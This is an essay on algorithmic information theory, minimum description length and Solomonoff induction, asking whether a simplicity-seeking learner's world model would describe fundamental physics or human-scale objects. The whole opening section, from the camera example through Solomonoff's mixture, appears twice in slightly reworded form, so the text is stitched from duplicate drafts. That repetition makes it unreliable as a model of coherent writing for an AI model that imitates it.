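# Simplicity Priors and Whether Learned World Models Describe Fundamental Physics

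## Learning by finding the shortest description

A computer program receives images from a camera overlooking a street and has to predict each one from those before it. After enough practice, it predicts them well. In its predictions, cars continue along the road, and a pedestrian who walks behind a tree comes out on the other side. The program now has a *world model*, the part of a learner that represents how its observations come about and what will happen next. What things does that model contain?

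The program might contain cars, pedestrians and a tree. It might instead contain particles, the laws that move them and a rule that turns their state into an image, with nothing that stands for a tree. These models differ in their *ontology*, the kinds of thing a world model treats as its basic units. A *human-scale model* is built from units that people have concepts for, such as pedestrians and trees, while a *physics-level model* is built from particles. The difference matters to anyone who wants to find something specific in the program, such as what the pedestrians value, because a model without pedestrians has no obvious place to look for it.

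Many different models fit the same images, so the images alone do not determine which one the program learns. A learner also needs a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data. A *simplicity prior* gives simpler hypotheses higher probability, and some people argue that with such a prior the program would learn the physics-level model. Judging that argument requires an exact definition of "simpler". Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, provides one by counting the bits in computer programs.

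### Program length

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates regularity by comparing two strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can produce it by printing "0001" 2,500 times and then halting. The second records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly contain the whole string and an instruction to print it.

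The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the *reference machine*, a general-purpose computer agreed on beforehand. In the version most authors now use, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an extra input. It measures how much is left to specify about x once y is available.

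Most strings have no short program because there are far more strings than short programs. At most one string in about a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Because compressible strings are so rare, finding a short program for a long record of camera images means finding real structure in the images.

The definition depends on U, and the usual reply is that it does not depend on U very much. Suppose machines A and B use different languages. Someone can write, once and for all, a program for B that interprets A's language. With that interpreter in front of it, any program for A runs on B. So B's shortest program for a string is longer than A's by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the string. The same holds in the other direction, which gives the *invariance theorem*:

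$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le C$$

The constant C depends on the two machines and not on x. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, concludes that the choice of machine hardly matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less satisfied, because the gap between the two complexities can be arbitrarily large if one chooses the machines after choosing a particular string. The complexities per digit converge as strings get longer only when the two machines are fixed first.

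The choice of machine can affect which ontology the shortest program uses. On a machine with a built-in instruction for "pedestrian", human-scale models of the street would be short, and the constant C would absorb the length of defining a pedestrian in plainer terms. More data would not necessarily help. If a particle model and a pedestrian model predicted the images equally well, the choice between them would depend only on program length, and a constant can decide that. People who reason with these measures usually assume a plain machine, something like an ordinary programming language, which is a sensible convention but does not follow from the theorem.

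### The two-part code

K(x) charges for everything in the data, noise included, and does not mark off which part of the program is the model. The *minimum description length* principle, or MDL, makes that separation. It tells a learner to choose the model H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data D with the model's help. For the second term there is a standard choice. If H gives the data the probability P(D|H), then L(D|H) = −log P(D|H), with logarithms to base 2. Data that the model expected cost few bits, and surprises cost many.

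Grünwald's physical example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object, with the time each fall took. One can list every entry, or write down the coefficients of the quadratic law relating height and time, the heights, and the small errors by which the measured times depart from the law. The second description is shorter if the table is long enough, because stating the law takes few bits and recording the errors takes many fewer than recording the full times.

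The numbers can be calculated in full for a smaller case: 10,000 binary digits, of which 2,000 are ones, in no particular order. The table compares four models of these digits, leaving out the few bits needed to specify the kind of model.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin, one frequency | 13 | 7,219 | about 7,233 |
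| Coin whose bias depends on the previous digit, two frequencies | 27 | about 7,219 | about 7,245 |
| The whole sequence, stored | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The biased-coin model needs one number, the count of ones. That count lies between 0 and 10,000, so it takes log(10,001), or about 13 bits. Each digit then takes 0.722 bits on average, since −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.722. A model with a second frequency always fits at least slightly better, but when the digits are independent, the better fit saves less than one bit on average, while the extra number takes about 13. Storing the sequence itself fits the data perfectly but doesn't compress it. Choosing the shortest description therefore guards against *overfitting*, which is treating the accidents of one sample as laws.

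For the camera, L(H) is the length of the world model, and L(D|H) covers whatever the model fails to predict, such as sensor noise or the moment a driver decides to turn.

The method's weakness is that L(H) depends on the code used to describe models, and the same model can be long under one code and short under another. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. If no codeword begins with another codeword, the numbers 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities, and each extra bit halves a model's probability. Grünwald reports that for many classes of model, any code that stays fixed as the data grow eventually leads to the right model. He adds that this gives little guidance for samples of a realistic size.

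### Solomonoff's mixture

MDL picks one model. *Solomonoff induction* keeps all of them. Feed the reference machine a random program, one coin flip per bit, and ask how likely its output is to begin with x. That probability is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where x* stands for any output that begins with x. Every program that reproduces the observations so far contributes to the sum, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The prediction for the next digit is a ratio:

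$$M(x_{n+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) = \frac{M(x_1 \ldots x_{n+1})}{M(x_1 \ldots x_n)}$$

Suppose only two programs fit the record so far, one of 100 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 110 bits that continues with a 0. The shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so the mixture gives the 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025. A 0 would rule out the shorter program and leave all the weight on the longer one. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), as Hutter notes, and the predictions converge quickly to the right digits on any sequence that a program can generate.

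One can also write the mixture as a weighted sum of probabilistic models, and in that form Sterkenburg derives a guarantee in two lines. Let model i have weight w(i) and give the data probability μ(D). The mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes the term w(i)μ(D), so it cannot be smaller than that term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

$$-\log M(D) \le -\log \mu(D) - \log w(i)$$

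The left side is the mixture's total prediction error in bits, and the first term on the right is the model's own. If the model has a weight of 2^(−500), the mixture does at most 500 bits worse than the model over the whole life of the camera. If the weights come from a code for models, the right side equals the two-part length L(H) + L(D|H), so the mixture never does worse than the best two-part code that uses the same weights.

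MDL returns one model with one ontology, whereas a Solomonoff mixture contains both physics-level and human-scale models. Any claim about the mixture's ontology can therefore only be about which models have most of the weight.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes much to this convergence. Giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight guarantees it, and a prior that favoured other programs would do that too. I think this is right about the long run, but the weights matter before then. In the bound above, the penalty for a model is −log w(i), which is small when the model's weight is large. A simplicity prior gives short models the smallest penalties, on the assumption that these are the models most worth learning with little error.

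## Learning by finding the shortest description

A computer program receives images one after another from a camera looking down on a street, and it has to predict each image from the ones before it. After enough practice, it predicts well that cars will continue along the road and that a pedestrian who walks behind a tree will come out on the other side. The program now contains a *world model*, the part of a learner that represents how its observations come about and what will happen next. What things does that model contain?

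The program might contain cars, pedestrians and a tree, or it might contain particles, the laws that move them and a rule that turns their state into an image, with nothing that represents a tree. These models differ in their *ontology*, the kinds of things they treat as basic units. A *human-scale model* is built from units that people have concepts for, such as pedestrians and trees, while a *physics-level model* is built from particles. The difference matters when someone wants to find something specific in the program, such as what the pedestrians value, because a model without pedestrians has no obvious place to look for it.

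Many different models fit the same images, so the images alone cannot determine which one the program learns. A learner also needs a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any data. A *simplicity prior* assigns higher probability to simpler hypotheses, and some people argue that a program with such a prior would learn the physics-level model. Judging this argument requires an exact definition of "simpler". Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, provides one by counting the bits in computer programs.

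### Program length

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates regularity by comparing two strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 from start to finish, so a one-line program can produce it by printing "0001" 2,500 times and halting. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly contain the whole string and an instruction to print it.

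The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the *reference machine*, a general-purpose computer chosen beforehand. Most authors now use a version in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends. A related quantity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an extra input. It measures how much more information is needed to specify x once y is available.

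Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. So a program that reproduces a long record of camera images, and is much shorter than the record, would have to exploit real structure in the images.

The definition depends on U, and the usual reply is that it does not depend on U very much. Suppose machines A and B use different languages. Someone can write, once and for all, a program for B that interprets A's language. With that interpreter in front of it, any program for A runs on B. So B's shortest program for a string is longer than A's by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the string. The same holds in the other direction, which gives the *invariance theorem*:

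$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le C$$

The constant C depends on the two machines and not on x. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, concludes that the definition is nearly independent of the machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less satisfied. The two complexities per digit converge as strings get longer if the machines are fixed in advance, but for any particular string, one can choose machines that make the gap between the complexities arbitrarily large.

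The choice of machine can affect which ontology the shortest model uses. On a machine with a built-in instruction for "pedestrian", human-scale models of the street would be short, because the code needed to define a pedestrian in plainer terms would be counted in the constant C instead of in the program. More data would not necessarily help. If a particle model and a pedestrian model predicted the images equally well, the choice between them would depend only on program length, and the constant could determine which was shorter. People who reason with these measures usually assume a plain machine, something like an ordinary programming language, which is a sensible convention but does not follow from the theorem.

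### The two-part code

K(x) charges for everything in the data, noise included, and does not mark off which part of the program is the model. The *minimum description length* principle, or MDL, makes that separation. A learner that follows it chooses the model H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data D with the model's help. For the second term there is a standard choice. If H gives the data the probability P(D|H), then L(D|H) = −log P(D|H), with logarithms to base 2. Data that were likely under the model cost few bits, and surprises cost many.

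Grünwald's physical example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object, with the time each fall took. One can list every entry, or write down the coefficients of the quadratic law that connects height and time, the heights, and the small errors by which the measured times depart from the law. If the table is long enough, the second description is shorter, because recording the errors instead of the full times saves more bits than the law takes to state.

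The table compares four models of a string of 10,000 binary digits, 2,000 of which are ones, arranged in no particular order. The comparison leaves out the few bits that specify which kind of model is used.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin, one frequency | 13 | 7,219 | about 7,233 |
| Coin whose bias depends on the previous digit, two frequencies | 27 | about 7,219 | about 7,245 |
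| The whole sequence, stored | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The biased coin needs one number, the count of ones, which lies between 0 and 10,000 and so takes log(10,001), or about 13 bits. Each digit then takes 0.722 bits on average, since −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.722. A second frequency can only improve the fit, but when the digits are independent, the improvement saves less than one bit on average, while the extra number adds 13. Storing the whole sequence gives a perfect fit but no compression. MDL therefore guards against *overfitting*, which is mistaking the accidents of one sample for laws.

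For the camera, L(H) is the length of the world model, and L(D|H) covers whatever the model fails to predict, such as sensor noise or the moment a driver decides to turn.

The method's weakness is that L(H), the length of a model's description, depends on the code used. The same model can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities, and a model whose description is one bit longer gets half the probability. Grünwald reports that for many classes of model, any code eventually works if it stays the same as the data grow and the true source is in the class. He adds that this gives little guidance for samples of a realistic size.

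### Solomonoff's mixture

MDL picks one model. *Solomonoff induction* keeps all of them. Feed the reference machine a random program, one coin flip per bit, and ask how likely its output is to begin with x. That probability is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where x* stands for any output that begins with x. Every program that reproduces the observations so far contributes to the sum, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The prediction for the next digit is a ratio:

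$$M(x_{n+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) = \frac{M(x_1 \ldots x_{n+1})}{M(x_1 \ldots x_n)}$$

Suppose only two programs fit the record, a 100-bit program that outputs a 1 next and a 110-bit program that outputs a 0. The shorter one weighs 2^10 = 1,024 times as much, so the mixture gives the 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025. If the next digit is a 0, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one remains. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), as Hutter notes. On any sequence that a program can generate, the predictions converge rapidly to the right digits.

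One can also write the mixture as a weighted sum of probabilistic models, and in that form Sterkenburg derives a guarantee in a few steps. Let model i have weight w(i) and give the data the probability μ(D). The mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes the term w(i)μ(D), so it cannot be smaller than that term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

$$-\log M(D) \le -\log \mu(D) - \log w(i)$$

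The left side is the mixture's total prediction error in bits, and the first term on the right is the model's. If the model's weight is 2^(−500), the mixture does at most 500 bits worse than that model over the whole life of the camera. If the weights come from a code for models, the right side equals the two-part length L(H) + L(D|H), so the mixture never does worse than the best two-part code with the same weights.

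MDL returns one model with one ontology, whereas a Solomonoff mixture contains both physics-level and human-scale models. A claim about the mixture's ontology can therefore only be a claim about which models have most of the weight.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes much to convergence, which is guaranteed because every computable hypothesis gets some positive weight. A prior that favoured quite different programs could share that property. He is right about the long run, but the weights matter before then because −log w(i) caps the mixture's extra loss relative to model i, and a larger weight lowers the cap. Choosing a simplicity prior is therefore a bet that the short models are the ones worth learning with little loss.

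### Uncomputability

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the same obstacle prevents computing K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. Running programs one at a time in order of length fails because some run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. A computer can instead run all programs in parallel and track the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. The shortest length found never increases and eventually equals K(x), but there is no general way to know when it has.

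A cleverer algorithm would not get around this. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an endless sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. So any method that succeeds on every computable sequence must be uncomputable. Approximations to Solomonoff's predictions approach the right values in the limit, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one.

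Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. A milder conclusion is that the mixture is still an ideal, describing what a learner with unlimited computation would believe. Practical methods depart from this ideal by restricting the class of models, as MDL usually does, or by penalizing programs for their running time as well as their length.

### The Game of Life

A street is too complicated for anyone to write down both of its descriptions in full. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised, is small enough. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or empty. Every cell has eight neighbours, four along its sides and four at its corners. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, set out the rules:

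- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies, and so does a live cell with one or none.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All births and deaths happen at once, and together they make up one *tick*. The game has no randomness and no player input after the start, so the first pattern determines everything that follows.

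One pattern of five live cells is the *glider*. Here it is over four ticks, with # for a live cell:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

On the first tick, two of the five cells die, three survive and two empty cells come alive. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right, and the cycle repeats forever if nothing interferes. Anyone watching Life on a screen sees a small object moving diagonally, although the cells themselves cannot move.

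The rules of Life are written in terms of cells, neighbours and numbers, and a complete program for the game needs no concept of a glider. But we can also describe the same grid as a population of objects, each with a kind, a position and a heading. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe different "species of objects" that move and interact in predictable ways in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If the street camera were pointed at a screen running Life, its program could predict the images with a model of cells or a model of gliders and other objects.

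### An ideal learner and a trained network

Two questions about that program are easy to confuse. The first is which description an ideal simplicity-seeking learner would favour. Answering it means choosing a reference machine, adding the length in bits of each model to the length of the data given that model, and comparing the totals. This requires no training, but because K is uncomputable, the answer will usually rest on argument and estimate.

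The other question is which description a real neural network learns. A network has a fixed architecture and limited computation for each prediction, and training adjusts its numerical weights rather than searching through programs by length. It also has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to learn some of the functions that fit its data rather than others, which need not match a preference for short programs. Measuring the length of a trained network requires choices about how to encode it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a two-part code for a network requires rounding its weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts. The prior over the weights is another choice, and according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), it determines the inductive bias of any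 training objective built on such a code.

For a network trained on Life, the second question is whether its internal states track cells, gliders or something people have no word for. Comparing program lengths may suggest what to expect, but finding out requires experiments on the network.

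## The argument that the shortest description of the world is physics

In the Game of Life, a model of cells gives a shorter two-part description of a long record of a busy grid than a model of gliders and other objects does, if the reference machine is a plain one. The rules for cells take a few lines. The object model needs an entry for each kind of object and for each way two objects can collide, because the outcome depends on their angle and timing. It also gives no prediction for a clump of live cells that has no entry.

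Some people think that the real world is like Life in this respect. Their argument has five premises:

1. The basic laws of physics are short.
2. The same laws cover every kind of observation.
3. Human-scale models need a great many separate facts, and they still predict less well.
4. The *bridge rule*, the part of a hypothesis that gives the learner's observations for each state of the modelled world, adds an affordable number of bits.
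5. Running time is free, because only length counts.

If all five hold, with enough data the shortest description of a learner's observations is a physics-level model, and a learner with a simplicity prior will put most of its weight on such models. This conclusion is about what an ideal learner would believe, and it doesn't require simple theories to be true more often than complicated ones.

### Whether the laws are short

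Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimated the length of a description of gravity and the standard model of particle physics, which covers the other known forces. The equations fit on one line, and adding the twenty or so measured constants brings the total to about a page. A second page defines the symbols, and a third supplies the underlying mathematics, such as numbers and sets. A program that uses this description to simulate the universe might take ten pages in all, or 20,000 bytes. Hutter conjectures that the shortest program could be a tenth as long. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 30,000 bytes.

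He calls these numbers a quick guess and lists several problems with them, including that the axioms are probably inconsistent with one another and that it is not obvious how to turn them into a working program. Still, even if the estimate were ten times too low, the laws would take only 1.6 million bits, which is small for a description of everything. The constants add little to this. Their digits may never end, but the learner needs only the digits that affect its observations, and twenty constants at 50 binary digits each take 1,000 bits.

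A more basic objection is that K is uncomputable, so physicists have no general way to compute the most concise description of the laws, as *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out. This does not undermine the claim that the laws are short, because any working program for them would prove that their complexity is no greater than the program's length. But showing that physics gives the *shortest* description also requires showing that no human-scale program is shorter, and there is no general method for proving this. The argument therefore has to rely on the plausibility of its claims about human-scale models.

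The argument also assumes that a computer can work out what the laws predict. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, thinks experience supports this, since nobody has found a physical system that computes something a Turing machine cannot. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the view that nature is computable. If nature is not computable, the physics-level model may not be among the programs, although a computable approximation to it could be.

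### Whether the same laws cover everything

Hutter regards chemistry and everything else in the world as emergent from the standard model and gravity. The argument assumes that the particles in a pedestrian obey the same laws as other particles, so a program running those laws would produce walking pedestrians without further instructions. An opponent might object that nobody has ever derived a pedestrian's behaviour from particle physics, but the argument does not require a derivation that a person could follow.

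Physicists have no agreed theory that unites gravity with the standard model. This gap matters for events such as the Big Bang, but not for predicting the images from a street camera. If the camera records only traffic, predicting its images may not require the standard model either. A rougher theory of atoms and light, with a constant pull towards the ground, might predict them equally well in fewer bits. Hutter's way of comparing theories penalizes an approximate theory for the observations it gets wrong, so if the rough theory gets none wrong, there is no penalty for the missing detail. The argument therefore supports the shortest physical theory that fits the learner's own record, which might not be a fundamental one. Adding the results of particle experiments to that record would be a reason to include more detail in the theory.

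### Whether human-scale models are long and inaccurate

A human-scale model of the street needs to cover how rain darkens asphalt, how coats fold and how headlights glare in a wet lens. Each of these regularities takes bits to state. In a physics-level model, they all follow from the same interactions between light and matter.

Hutter's example from astronomy shows how a theory further removed from the observations can give a shorter total description. The data are all the astronomical tables available in 1600. An Earth-centred model describes the positions in the tables almost directly, while a Sun-centred model must also convert its positions into those seen from the Earth, much as a physics-level model needs a bridge rule. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more bits than the conversion added. But the Earth-centred model is also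 less accurate and needs extra bits to correct its errors, which in Hutter's view makes the Sun-centred model clearly superior.

The street is a harder case because the camera records so little about the particles. A physics-level model given the position of every atom in a pedestrian might predict the next step very well. But a learner that has only the images must average over all the arrangements of atoms that fit them, and the result may be close to the forecast of a good human-scale model. Physics therefore improves predictions only to the extent that the observations contain information about the microscopic state, and with a blurry camera the improvement could be tiny.

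The last two premises concern the length of the bridge rule and running time. Hutter thinks that specifying an observer's location takes very few bits, but a bridge rule also has to specify how the camera turns light into numbers, so its total length is uncertain. By definition, K does not include running time, but a learner with a time bound could not use the very inefficient simulation that Hutter has in mind.

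### The dominance bound

One theorem seems to support the argument. It is the guarantee that Sterkenburg derives for mixtures, with a model's weight now tied to program length. Let μ be any computable model that assigns probabilities to possible records of observations, such as a physics-level model with its bridge rule. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine turn coin flips into records with the probabilities μ assigns.

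Random input begins with that program with a probability of 2^(−K(μ)), and the remaining bits then serve as the coin flips. So μ has at least that weight in Solomonoff's mixture:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property, called *dominance*, means that the mixture's total prediction error exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the record is. If a physics-level model takes 10^6 bits to describe, then over nine billion images the mixture's average error is at most about 0.0001 bits per image higher than that model's, so it predicts almost as well.

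The theorem's bound restricts the mixture's predictions but leaves open the internal structure of the programs that make them. μ only assigns probabilities to records. Two programs can compute the same μ in different ways, one by simulating particles and the other by simulating cars and pedestrians, and the bound is identical for both. It also holds for every other computable model, including each human-scale one. The theorem therefore does not show that the mixture contains physics in any interesting sense. A conclusion about ontology still requires comparing the lengths of particular programs.

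### When physics overtakes

Nobody has measured the lengths of these programs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a human-scale model is 10^7 bits long and needs 0.01 more bits to encode each observation than a physics-level model does. The table shows the total bits for each model, leaving out the bits that both need to encode the data. It includes two possible values for the combined length of the laws and bridge rule.

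| Observations | Human-scale model | Physics-level model, 10^6 bits | Physics-level model, 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^7 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 10^9 | 2 × 10^7 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 9 × 10^9 | 10^8 | 10^6 | 10^8 |
| 10^11 | about 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^8 |

If the laws and bridge rule take 10^6 bits, the physics-level model has the shorter description from the start. If they take 10^8, the model starts 9 × 10^7 bits behind its rival and gains 0.01 bits per observation, so it draws level after 9 × 10^9 observations, or nine and a half years for a camera that takes 30 images a second. Its weight relative to its rival then doubles with every 100 further observations, reaching a ratio of about 1,000 to one after only 1,000 more.

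The example favors physics partly because it assumes that the human-scale model stays the same. Suppose that adding another 10^7 bits of facts about streets cuts that model's extra loss to 0.001 bits per observation. The larger model overtakes the original after about 1.1 × 10^9 observations, and the 10^8-bit physics-level model overtakes the larger one only after 8 × 10^10, or roughly 85 years. Each further improvement of this kind delays physics more. The physics-level model is certain to overtake eventually only if the extra loss of every shorter human-scale model stays above some fixed minimum per observation. If one of those models predicts just as well as physics, the physics-level model never overtakes it.

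### Chance events and initial conditions

The record can need a long description even if the laws are short. Müller gives the example of a single quantum particle whose spin an experimenter measures alternately in two directions. The rules that give the probabilities are simple, but the results are like tosses of a fair coin, and a long list of them has no short description. Some of the noise in the camera's sensor comes from such events, and no model can predict it. Hutter points out that observations which none of the competing theories predict add the same number of bits to each theory's total, so they can be left out of the comparison.

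The starting state seems to be a particular problem for physics. A human-scale model can ignore the positions of air molecules, but a simulation of particles has to give each one a position. If a hypothesis had to list every position, the list would be so long that no shortening elsewhere could make up for it.

A physics-level model does not have to list every detail of the starting state. Suppose the starting state takes 1,000 bits to specify and only ten of those bits ever affect an image. A hypothesis that fixes the whole state needs all 1,000 bits. One that treats all starting states as equally likely gives the observed images a probability of one in 1,024, so encoding them takes only ten bits. Solomonoff's mixture does this averaging automatically, because it contains 2^990 programs that differ only in the 990 irrelevant bits, and their small weights add up to the same total. The model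 does have to include a rule for the probabilities of starting states, but that rule may be short. Müller cites the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that the quantum state of the universe around the Big Bang had a very short description.

Starting from a simple Big Bang, a physics-level model must still single out one particular street. *Algorithmic complexity*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, notes that a program that prints every possible book is much simpler than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. Similarly, the Earth is more complex than the laws of physics, because the laws alone do not pick it out from everything else they allow. A physics-level model, too, needs bits to specify particular facts about the street, such as where the tree stands.

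A human-scale model also has to include those facts, in addition to its general knowledge of trees and people, so much of the extra length is common to both descriptions. But I see no general reason why the extra length should be equal. The history behind the street involves many chance events, and the images show the results of some of them. A physics-level program could avoid simulating that history by starting yesterday, with the street already in place, but it would then need a compact description of the street. The most compact one might well use a subroutine for trees, in which case the shortest physics-level program would contain something human-scale in its initial conditions.

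### Short programs and simple ontologies

The argument measures simplicity by program length. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* objects that program length is a property of how someone writes a theory down. When people prefer simple theories, they usually care about what exists according to the theory.

Philosophers distinguish *syntactic simplicity*, which depends on the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from *ontological simplicity*, which depends on the number of kinds of thing it postulates (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simplicity*). Making a theory simpler in one sense typically makes it less simple in the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it, to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. This added an object to their picture of the world but let them keep the laws of motion simple.

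Whether physics is ontologically simple depends on what one counts. A physical description of a street contains few kinds of particle but an enormous number of individual particles, while a human-scale model contains many kinds of thing but far fewer individuals. Most philosophers who write about the subject count kinds, which favours physics. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer would count only fundamental entities. On his view, a physicist can believe in trees without making the ontology less simple, because trees are made of particles and so are not fundamental.

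*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* proposes a prior that gives equal probability to each ontology, or broad theory of what the world is made of, and then divides that probability among the theory's specific versions. If there are two theories, one with ten versions and one with 1,000, each version of the first gets 1/20 and each version of the second gets 1/2,000. The prior therefore penalises theories with many adjustable details without using program length. It would probably favour physics too, since a human-scale model has many more details to adjust. As the post acknowledges, it is hard to decide what counts as one broad theory. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles.

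Ontological simplicity may not be evidence of anything. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) examined four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in empirical science. He found that none extends naturally to philosophical disputes such as whether everything is physical, and concluded that parsimony has no evidential value in typical philosophical contexts. A choice between a particle model and an object model that predict the same images looks a lot like one of those disputes. If Huemer is right, counting entities gives no reason to think either model is true. But a learner that weights programs by length would still prefer the shorter program, so this objection mostly concerns whether the learner's preference is justified.

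### The choice of machine

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem because it can change which model the learner ranks higher. In the invented example, built-in instructions for pedestrians, cars and trees might shrink the human-scale model from 10^7 bits to 10^5. A physics-level model of 10^6 bits would then lose its initial advantage and need 9 × 10^7 observations, or about five weeks of images, to catch up. That delay is modest, but a machine less favorable to physics could make it arbitrarily long. A commenter on *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* points out more generally that one can build a machine to suit any ontology rich enough to support general computation.

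A persuasive reply is that a machine with built-in pedestrians is itself complicated, but measuring its complexity requires another machine, and the same question arises about that machine.

Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection, that Solomonoff's theory does not justify *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine appears to favor short programs. But a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces the same class of mixtures across all universal machines, and with that coin a program's probability depends on its heads and tails as well as its length. Dominance is the property that the mixtures keep under every description, so the preference for short programs may be only one way of describing them.

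Sterkenburg also notes that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. Any learner therefore favours simplicity in some sense, and saying so is informative only when someone specifies the measure. To him, defending a plain machine as the most natural choice looks like arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the theory itself does not supply.

I think this is correct, so the argument for physics needs a sixth premise, which is that the learner's measure of simplicity resembles program length on a plain machine. We can stipulate this for an imagined ideal learner.

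### Müller's derivation of simple laws

Müller's work suggests that some of the argument holds without choosing a particular universal machine. He starts with an observer, whose state is a string of bits, and does not assume an external world. His only postulate about how the state changes is that Solomonoff's probabilities, adjusted to add up to one, give the chance of each next bit. He means these as real chances rather than anyone's degrees of belief. He counts a statement as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine.

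His first result concerns regularities. It applies to any yes-or-no test that a computer can run on the observer's state and that can always be passed again once it has been passed. If the state has passed the test at every step so far, the chance that it fails at the next step goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The sum of these chances over all steps is at most about the complexity of the test, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

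Simplicity affects how quickly an observer learns a regularity. Müller compares the test "the last bit is 1" with a contrived one that switches to "the last bit is 0" after some very large and complicated number of steps. The two tests agree before the switch, so the same record supports both. The simpler regularity stabilizes much faster, and at the switching point the observer should expect the last bit to still be 1. This partly answers Sterkenburg, although the constant still allows a strange machine to reverse which test stabilizes first for any particular pair.

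The second result, about laws, is that for any computable model μ, the observer's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). This follows from dominance, because M gives every event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, and convergence is certain under μ. Simpler laws therefore have a higher guaranteed minimum chance of emerging. Müller argues that an observer should expect to find what looks like an external world, with simple probabilistic laws and a simple beginning.

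The guarantee is weak for any particular law. If K(μ) is 160,000 bits, Hutter's higher estimate for known physics, the guaranteed probability is 2^(−160,000), and adding a bridge rule would lower it further. This is only a lower bound, and Müller does not know whether convergence to some computable law is certain. He also cannot derive which laws an observer will find. The result makes simple laws unsurprising if one accepts his postulate, but it does not single out the standard model.

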